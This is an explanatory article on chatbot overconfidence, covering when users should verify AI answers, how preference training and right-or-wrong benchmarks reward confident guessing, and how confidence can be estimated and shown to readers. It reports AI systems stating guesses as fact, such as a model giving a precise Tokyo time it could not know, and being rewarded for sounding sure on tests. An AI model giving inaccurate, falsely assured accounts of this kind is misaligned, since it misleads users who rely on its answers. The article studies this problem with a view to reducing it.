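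The participants had some excuse for trusting the AI, since they had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Someone who usually gets correct answers from chatbots could reasonably expect one to know the colour of a football shirt. When the researchers put the same questions to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right about the others. Marcoccia and colleagues note that following an AI's advice is usually rational, which is why they made the advice wrong. They haven't tested whether people would also stop declining to answer if the advice were mostly right, but in that case people would often be better off answering.

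### When checking isn't worth the trouble

Looking up every answer would defeat the purpose of asking a chatbot. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI strategically, weighing the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from it. The response to the ten-cent payments fits this account, since people relied on the AI less when errors cost them money.

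Suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being correct, and acting on it when it is wrong costs *L*. Checking costs *C* and finds an error, if there is one, with probability *s*. Checking saves (1 − *q*)*sL* on average, so it is worthwhile only if

*C* < (1 − *q*)*sL*, or equivalently *L* > *C* / ((1 − *q*)*s*).

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for when AI agents should check what they receive from one another.

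If a source is right 95% of the time and a check takes two minutes and always works, checking is worthwhile when a wrong answer would set the reader back more than 2/0.05 = 40 minutes. A reader who wants to settle an argument about a film would lose far less than that by being wrong, so it is reasonable to accept the answer unchecked. Missing a voter registration deadline is a much greater loss, so that answer is worth checking. The threshold falls as the error rate rises. For questions about voting logistics, where between one in ten and one in three answers were wrong depending on the service, it is 20 minutes at the lower error rate and 6 at the higher.

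A reader who finds an error still has to find the right answer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the effort of redoing the work after a check finds a mistake. If that effort is *R*, the benefit of catching an error falls from *L* to *L* − *R*, which makes checking less attractive.

Checking an answer is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists slow or patchy internet, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local reference works as obstacles. For people who face them, accepting an unchecked answer may more often be the better choice, although the errors do just as much harm.

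When readers can't check an answer, they have to either use it or do without it. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example with two kinds of user. The first gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a false one. The second has more at stake, and gains 3 or loses 10. If a fifth of the answers are false, using them unchecked gains the first user an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 per answer and the second 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, so both do better than if they had never asked. If a quarter are false, the first user still gains, but the second loses an average of 0.25 per answer.

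Doubt can also lead readers to reject an AI's correct answers, which Yazan and colleagues describe as underreliance. If a source is right 95% of the time and a reader can't tell its true answers from its false ones, the reader will reject an average of 19 true answers for every false one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from its reanalysis of an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was consistently better at this than the participants, who would have scored higher if they had always followed it.

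This defence of readers who trust chatbots assumes that they know roughly how often chatbots are wrong. They may not, because a fairly reliable source gives them few chances to learn. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, about 36% of people who check 20 answers will find no errors (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves more generally that it gets harder to test whether a model's stated confidence is accurate as its errors become rarer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that occasional checks are still useful when errors are rare, because they stop people from becoming complacent.

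Readers also don't always trust answers less when the question is harder. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people researched products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those using the AI tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where its accuracy was low.

The defence also assumes that correct answers help, which they don't always do. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. A trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit, but if there was none, nothing made up for the harm the misleading explanations did.

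### Knowing which answers to doubt

When readers do lose out by trusting an AI, the loss can come from following it too often or from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues separate the two. Let *R* now be the best score anyone could get by choosing between the AI's answer and their own, and *B* the score a person actually gets. Let *M* be the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as that person does. Then

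*R* − *B* = (*R* − *M*) + (*M* − *B*).

The first part is the loss from trusting the AI too much or too little, and the second is the loss from poor discernment.

Suppose a reader and a chatbot disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on six. A reader with perfect judgment would follow it on those six and score ten. A reader who follows it on seven can score nine at most, so trusting it once too often loses only one point. But if the reader picks the seven at random, the expected score is 7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 5.4, so failing to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones loses another 3.6 points on average.

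Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. As the original researchers had suspected, participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it reduced their accuracy far more.

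Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five versions of an AI that differed in accuracy and in discernment, meaning how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. After answering, each person saw an AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and could change their own answer.

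| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People ended up about as accurate as the AI when its confidence scores were uninformative. They did 11 points better when the scores were almost perfect, even though the AI was no more accurate. The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, yet people did better with it than with three of the more accurate ones.

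These participants saw a number next to every answer, learned the correct colour after every round and could see the dots. Chatbot users rarely have all these advantages. Li and Steyvers show mathematically that if people's own answers are no better than guesses, the AI's discernment makes no difference, because they should always follow the AI. This may be why the matched wording in the earlier experiment made people better at spotting doubtful answers but no better at choosing the right ones.

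A reader who can look things up can also check some of the answers, and discernment helps in choosing which ones. If five of 100 answers are wrong and the reader is willing to check 20 at two minutes each, the checking takes 40 minutes. With no discernment, those 20 will contain one error on average, so checking saves time only if an uncaught error would waste more than 40 minutes. With an AUC of about 0.6, like that of readers of ordinary explanations, the 20 might contain two errors, which lowers the threshold to 20 minutes. With an AUC of about 0.8, slightly better than that of the models' own confidence, they might contain four, which lowers it to 10 minutes.

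All three readers could have the same average trust in the chatbot, and 95% would be the right amount. Their main problem is that they can't tell which five of the 100 answers to doubt, and a chatbot that words them all the same way gives little help.

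## Why training makes chatbots sound sure

Chatbots tend to word their doubtful answers like their reliable ones because of how developers train and test them. A model first learns to imitate written text. Its developers then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly, and judge their progress with tests that mark each answer right or wrong. Imitation produces many of the wrong answers, and the later steps do little to make those answers sound uncertain.

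### Imitating text

People rarely write down what they don't know. An obituary gives a date of birth, and an encyclopedia usually leaves out facts its editors couldn't find. A model that imitates such text therefore tends to answer a question about someone's birthday with a date.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why chatbots often get dates wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

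Nothing in the training text marks a sentence as true or false, so a model has to rely on patterns. Models now rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares this to photographs, from which a program can learn to tell cats from dogs but could never learn to tell a pet's birthday.

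Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on errors by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given sentence is valid. Half the sentences in this task are valid and half are random errors. The model serves as the judge: a sentence counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this judge misclassifies a share *m* of the sentences, then the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

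2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of valid answers to a question, *E* is the number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures the model's miscalibration, which ordinary training on text keeps small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is only about 0.005. A judge with no information about someone's birthday misclassifies half the sentences, so nearly all the dates the model writes for such people will be wrong.

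The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an idea of how common these errors are. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

A model could avoid all these errors by always replying "I don't know", but then it wouldn't be imitating the text. Even a well-calibrated model can make them. If it gives each of 365 dates an equal probability, those probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty, but the reader sees only the date it picks, with no sign that it was a guess. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage, and less so after the later training.

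Imitation doesn't fully explain the assured tone, because people also write hedges such as "I think" and "probably". Zhou and colleagues, who ran the Marvin game, compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. When asked to express how sure they were, the versions that had only imitated text used more hedges than boosters, which are expressions of certainty. So did a version of GPT-3 that was also trained on examples of good answers. The versions that had been through preference training used more boosters than hedges.

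### What raters reward

In preference training, raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then adjust the model so that it gives more answers like the chosen ones. The model's style comes to reflect the raters' tastes, including any they don't know they have.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied these preferences using 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions, how-to guides and other texts from five models. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to write in particular ways, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Separate groups of paid raters judged the texts' overall quality, errors and assertiveness.

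Assertiveness correlated strongly with rated quality (*r* = 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the tone caused the high ratings. When they asked for a recipe for sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious replied that it didn't know much about it and offered to explain regular gin. A rater had good reason to mark that answer down for not giving the recipe, whatever its tone.

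The error counts are better evidence that tone misled the raters, who had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate how many contained a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to raters | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
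| No style given | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The raters' figure was more than half the researchers' for cautious texts but less than a tenth for assertive ones. The sample had about 60 texts per instruction, so the researchers' percentages are rough, and they weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the raters were far enough off that these problems probably don't explain the whole difference between their figures and the researchers'.

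In a separate experiment with 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings more than any other fault. Factual errors lowered them much less. Training on such ratings penalizes a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly, especially if the wrong answer sounds so sure that raters miss the error.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which had been through preference training, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways. Another model, Command 52B, got good ratings with a less assertive style, so a model doesn't have to sound sure to please raters.

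### How a reward model picks up the preference

Raters can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually train a reward model on the raters' choices and let it score the rest. In the usual method, the scores *R*₁ and *R*₂ of two answers imply a probability that a rater would choose answer 1:

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)).

Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model questions about capitals, each paired with only the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. Under the formula that converts score gaps into probabilities, a rater would be expected to choose a plain opening over an uncertain one 99.7% of the time, given the gap of 5.89 between their average scores.

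The raters' own choices were much less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues searched the four datasets used to train the reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. Boosters appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, so a text with a booster was chosen about 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts slightly more often than texts with hedges or boosters, and texts with boosters slightly more often than texts with hedges.

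The raters were therefore biased against hedges but not towards boosters. They liked plain statements best, which is also how encyclopedias are written.

The reward model's gap may be so much wider because of how Zhou and colleagues tested it. An opening such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" isn't a complete answer, and a reward model trained on complete answers may score it oddly. The scores are therefore better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. Even a small bias could matter, though, because preference training keeps adjusting the chatbot towards whatever scores higher.

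Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using complete answers. They made two copies of each answer, then added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. Chatbots showed the same bias after preference training. When asked how sure they were, they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models had used a wider range of scores.

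### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to correct this bias. In one, they trained the reward model further on answers with confidence scores attached. It learns to score a chosen answer higher when the stated confidence is high, and a rejected answer higher when the stated confidence is low.

The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how developers use its scores. The training program removes the stated confidence from the answer and obtains a score *r* for what remains. It then compares *r* with a running average of recent scores, *r̄*. If *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's reward is

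*r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5).

Suppose the average score is 1. A good answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 4.6 with a stated confidence of 90%, and 1.4 with 10%. A poor answer that scores −1 receives −2.6 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

The first correction lowered the calibration error of a small Llama 3 model on maths word problems by 6.44 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less reliably. On a set of science questions, the same model did this worse after either correction than after ordinary preference training.

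Both corrections treat an answer as good if it resembles what raters chose, without checking it against an answer key. If the raters missed an error because the answer sounded assured, the corrections would teach the model to state high confidence in a wrong answer. The corrections also act on a numerical score, and putting that score into words that readers understand is a separate problem.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

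The raters' dislike of hedges helps explain why chatbots leave out "I'm not sure, but". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for chatbots answering when they could decline.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it replies "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it averages 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones. Ranking models by the share of correct answers therefore favors guessing, even at a birthday, where the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

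A penalty for errors can reverse the ranking. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*,

which is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). For a guess with a 20% chance, the break-even penalty is a quarter of a point. With a penalty of one point, the guesser in the example would score 68 − 32 = 36, well below the 60 points for declining.

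Examiners can also choose the confidence threshold *t* above which answering is worthwhile, then set the penalty for a wrong answer to *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three for 75%, and nine for 90%. (The paper gives two points for 75%, but its formula gives three.) Some school exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

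Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each test question to state a confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, whether a model scores best by guessing more or less often will depend on how heavily the test penalizes wrong answers, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. If the threshold is stated, the same model can score best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough.

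Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer with invented facts. Separate tests for hallucinations exist, but the researchers think these will have little effect while developers compete on the others.

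The arithmetic is sound, but how much it explains depends on how much developers train their models to do well on these tests. OpenAI says that the tests motivate developers to build models that guess, though they don't directly cause hallucinations. The effect would be more direct if a developer used the same right-or-wrong scores as rewards during training.

Test scoring explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. On a multiple-choice test only the chosen letter counts, so "I'm not sure, but B" can earn as much as "B". Such tests favour models that always answer, and raters prefer answers without hedges, so together they encourage models to state guesses without signalling doubt.

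### What developers ask for and what their models do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has nonetheless included the instruction "Express uncertainty" since the first version in May 2024. OpenAI said then that it planned to give the document to the people who carry out preference training. The April version of the *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of mistakes. OpenAI summarizes the rule in its article on hallucinations, saying that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

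However, "Express uncertainty" was only a "guideline" in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, ranked below "Do not lie", according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) bars customisation from overriding anything above the guideline level. If "Express uncertainty" was still a guideline then, a customised chatbot could hedge less without breaking that rule.

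In the most recent changes, on August 18, 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

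A written rule affects a model only if training rewards following it, so the models' behaviour is better evidence than the rule. OpenAI's article compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Response | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered a slightly larger share of questions correctly, but it was wrong about three times as often. A penalty of just a twenty-fifth of a point per error would make the two models' scores equal, and any larger penalty would put the newer model ahead.

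When the newer model did answer, it was also right more often, 46% of the time compared with the older model's 24%. It still answered too readily for a reader who minds an error as much as they value a correct answer. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −4 per hundred questions, slightly worse than the zero it would get by declining them all.

Models that reason before answering don't always show this restraint. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and its smaller version. The company suggested that reasoning might help models detect when they lack an answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined.

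OpenAI chose this comparison to illustrate its argument, and both models date from 2025. In more recent results from *Humanity's First Exam*, wrong answers from Anthropic's models showed doubt more often than those from Google's or OpenAI's. All three companies start by training models to imitate text, so the difference probably comes from what they do after that. Most wrong answers from all three companies' models still showed no doubt, two years after the research on raters and reward models.

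### Are chatbots indifferent to the truth?

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that preference training rewards chatbots for sounding assured. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter only wants to make an impression and doesn't care what is true. Language models have no such motives, so DeVilling applies the distinction to the rewards used to train them. If the reward depends on how helpful and fluent an answer seems to a rater, the truth has no influence on what the model learns. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference".

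In one of the paper's examples, a model gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. When the user questioned this, it replied that it had no access to the time. According to DeVilling, the model first gave a precise time because such answers look more helpful.

DeVilling also argues that good calibration would not solve the problem. A model can assign 70% confidence to its answers, be right about 70% of the time, and still word each one as "The answer is X", so readers never learn that about three in ten are wrong. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were in a similar position.

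OpenAI is more hopeful in its article, arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer, and that even a weak model can learn when to do so. A small model with no Māori can easily decline a question in that language, but one with some Māori has the harder task of determining whether it has enough to answer. On this view, models guess confidently because of how developers score their answers, and better scoring would reduce the guessing.

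The evidence suggests that training gives some weight to truth. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors lowered the raters' scores, although refusals lowered them more. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training after the imitation stage made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Preference training seems to reward truth when raters can recognise it, which excludes many of the obscure facts people look up. DeVilling presents examples and a conceptual argument but no new data, so the paper can't show that truth has no effect.

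DeVilling doesn't think the problem is permanent either, and proposes that raters reward answers that make their uncertainty clear and penalise unjustified confidence, even when the answer turns out to be right. DeVilling also suggests using a ratio of how confident an answer sounds to how much evidence supports it, with 1 as the ideal, but acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence.

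Both sides therefore blame the rewards and think developers can change them, but Kalai and colleagues would start with the tests and DeVilling with what raters look for. New tests alone could produce a model that declines more often but still states its remaining guesses as fact, because raters would still mark down hedges. New instructions for raters could make a model hedge more, but it would then be at a disadvantage on any test that gives no credit for "I don't know".

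## Telling readers how sure the model is, in words and on screen

Even if developers rewarded chatbots for expressing uncertainty, the chatbots would still need a good estimate of when they are likely to be wrong, and readers would need some way to see it. A confidence indicator is a label, percentage, colour or phrase added to an answer to show how sure the system is. It is useful only if it shows more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and if readers understand it and act on it. An accurate "85%" can mislead a reader who thinks it means the system has already checked the answer, and even a phrase that everyone understands is useless if the model attaches it to answers at random.

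### Estimating a model's confidence

Developers can estimate confidence from the probabilities a model computes as it writes. A single word may consist of several tokens, so *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* uses the average of their logarithms. If the tokens have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the word's uncertainty is

1 − exp[(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*].

Suppose a model writes the word "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.29.

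Showing readers a model's word probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. But these probabilities show how sure the model is of the next word, which can differ from how sure it is of a fact. When asked for the capital of Mauritania, a model might give "Nouakchott" and "The capital" each a probability of about 50% as the start of its answer, even if it would name the same city every time.

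Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Answers that mean the same thing count as agreeing, even if they are worded differently. DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, would get a low score. However, ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and a model that has picked up a popular misconception may repeat it all ten times.

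Developers can also ask the model how sure it is. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* notes that this works with any model and adds little overhead. The model's stated scores tend to be too high, though, and Leng and colleagues found that preference training pushes them towards the top of the scale.

A fourth option is to train a separate program to predict which statements are true. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, did this for a tool that helps people check long answers. They collected 7,059 words, sentences and longer passages from 150 AI-written texts, and had an AI judge with web search label whether the evidence supported each one. They then fitted a standard statistical model, logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a passage is supported as

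1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*).

Here *z* is a weighted sum of signals from the model's writing process, adjusted for whether the item is a word, a sentence or a longer passage. This ties the estimate to outside evidence, but the program can learn the AI judge's mistakes.

### From a number to a phrase

A model can have a good internal estimate and still state every answer as fact. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure of how well the wording matches the estimate. For an answer with *n* claims, it is

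faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |*dᵢ* − *cᵢ*|,

where *dᵢ* is how decisively the answer states claim *i* and *cᵢ* is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model names Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu in six out of ten attempts, so its confidence is 0.6. The plain statement "It's Luganville" sounds completely sure, so its decisiveness is 1, but its faithfulness is 0.6 because the wording sounds surer than the model is. A hedged version that sounds 60% sure would have a faithfulness of 1. A plain statement from a model that named Luganville all ten times would also score 1, even though the capital is Port Vila, because faithfulness measures whether the wording matches the model's confidence, not whether the answer is correct.

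Yona and colleagues found that the models they tested did this poorly. They usually answered decisively even when their confidence was low, and when prompted to express doubt, they hedged in ways that matched their confidence only loosely. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Rudner and Cohan (2025) tested a wider range of models, questions and prompts, and found that models still largely failed to match their wording to their confidence. Standard prompts brought only marginal gains. Prompts that the researchers based on studies of how people reflect on their own thinking improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

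Models seem to have the vocabulary to express uncertainty. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using phrases such as "probably" or "highly unlikely". Seven gave numbers much like people's. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some probability words but not others, and diverged from them more when the prompts used gendered roles or Chinese. A model can therefore interpret "probably" reasonably well and still not use it where it applies to its own answers.

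A model's phrases can also mean different things in different subjects. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often a model was right when it used a particular phrase, such as "fairly confident". The figure was fairly stable across similar questions but inconsistent when the type of question changed. A user who has learned how far to trust a chatbot's "fairly confident" on history questions may badly misjudge it on medical ones.

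Careful prompting and further training can make a model's hedges more reliable. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to score hedges. The researchers had a language model write 50 answers to each question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusing to reply. One question was how old the pianist Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to play at the White House. People rated how confident the sentences sounded, and the researchers used these ratings to train a small program that converts hedges into scores. Most current models' hedges were unreliable by this measure, but a carefully designed prompt made them competitive with other ways of estimating confidence. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, improved them again.

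In 2024, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur fine-tuned models on graded hedges. They measured a model's confidence in its answers, turned each estimate into a phrase, added the phrase to the answer and trained the model on the result. The models learned to produce well-calibrated hedges, particularly for answers with a single claim. An answer about a city's capital status, population and founding date is harder to hedge, because each claim may need a different phrase.

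These tests cover only the models' wording, so they can't show how readers would respond to it. Readers also interpret the same phrase differently. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue that models should adapt how they express doubt to each user. That might help a Japanese speaker who discounts hedges as politeness, but developers would find it harder to test a chatbot's hedges once for everyone.

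### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect people who can look things up. In September 2023, 404 people in the US each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers with links from a fictional "AI System A". The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

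The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw plain AI answers and another saw none. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
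| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported searching the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy by about nine points. These hedges also lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers and their willingness to use the AI. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures.

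Accuracy rose even though hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones, since the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. People probably did better because they trusted a poor source less. The AI was right half the time, while people without it got 74% right and spent less time per question, so almost anything that sent people back to their own research would have helped.

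The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is weaker. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or agreement. Within the groups, agreement actually fell more with impersonal hedges. People in that group agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, the drop from 79.5% to 73.4% was not significant.

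One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the whole system, while "It's not clear" makes them doubt the particular answer. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw the first-person wording mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the impersonal wording. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a difficult question (51.5% against 41.3%).

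A few participants thought the AI hedged to seem more human or to avoid liability. A reader who takes a hedge as a legal precaution has little reason to check the answer.

### A medium amount of doubt

In a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice expressed high, medium or low uncertainty, in phrases such as "It could be" or "I'm sure that". Medium uncertainty led to the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the AI was accurate.

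This doesn't show that chatbots should express medium doubt about everything. If the same wording earns the most trust for both accurate and inaccurate advice, it makes an AI more pleasant to use without helping people know when to rely on it. Xu and colleagues describe the medium level as "plain text", so it may have been closer to a plain statement than a mild hedge. That would fit the evidence that raters like plain statements best. The researchers recommend putting accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

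A word game also has no settled fact to look up. A clue can suggest several words, so an adviser who says "it could be" may be describing an ambiguous clue rather than admitting ignorance.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

Developers can also show the model's confidence with indicators outside the answer's text. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such indicators through interviews, a survey and a large experiment.

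They first interviewed eight chatbot users in the US, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a conversation about a medicine's side effects. All eight thought it would be useful to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so there was no need to verify anything. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

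How readers interpret a confidence score affects how they check the answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and is marked "80%". A reader who thinks this means eight of the claims are right will look for two errors, while one who thinks it is the probability that the whole answer is right will usually expect none.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of where the numbers came from. They used the model's stated confidence mainly to decide how much research to do themselves. They would forgive low confidence in a right answer, but one said they would probably stop using AI if it gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

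The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. The share who thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident ranged from 59% for everyday questions, such as recipes, to 77% for legal advice and 79% for health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They were more likely to look for information elsewhere or review the sources it gave.

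In the experiment, each of the 5,151 participants spent at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong plant answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

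The researchers added one of five indicators to the answer, or none. Three showed high or low confidence beneath the answer: a text label, a percentage (85% or 30%) and a more prominent speech bubble. The fourth showed source icons but no confidence level. The fifth combined the icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" when confidence was high, or advice to double-check when it was low.

People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a right answer would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a wrong one only about 55% of the time. People were very poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though one wrong answer multiplied where it should have divided.

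The type of indicator explained about 0.2% of the variation in the ratings, once other factors were set aside, and no two types differed significantly. The level of confidence it showed mattered slightly more. People rated answers marked with high confidence 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62, a drop about as large as the one caused by an actual error.

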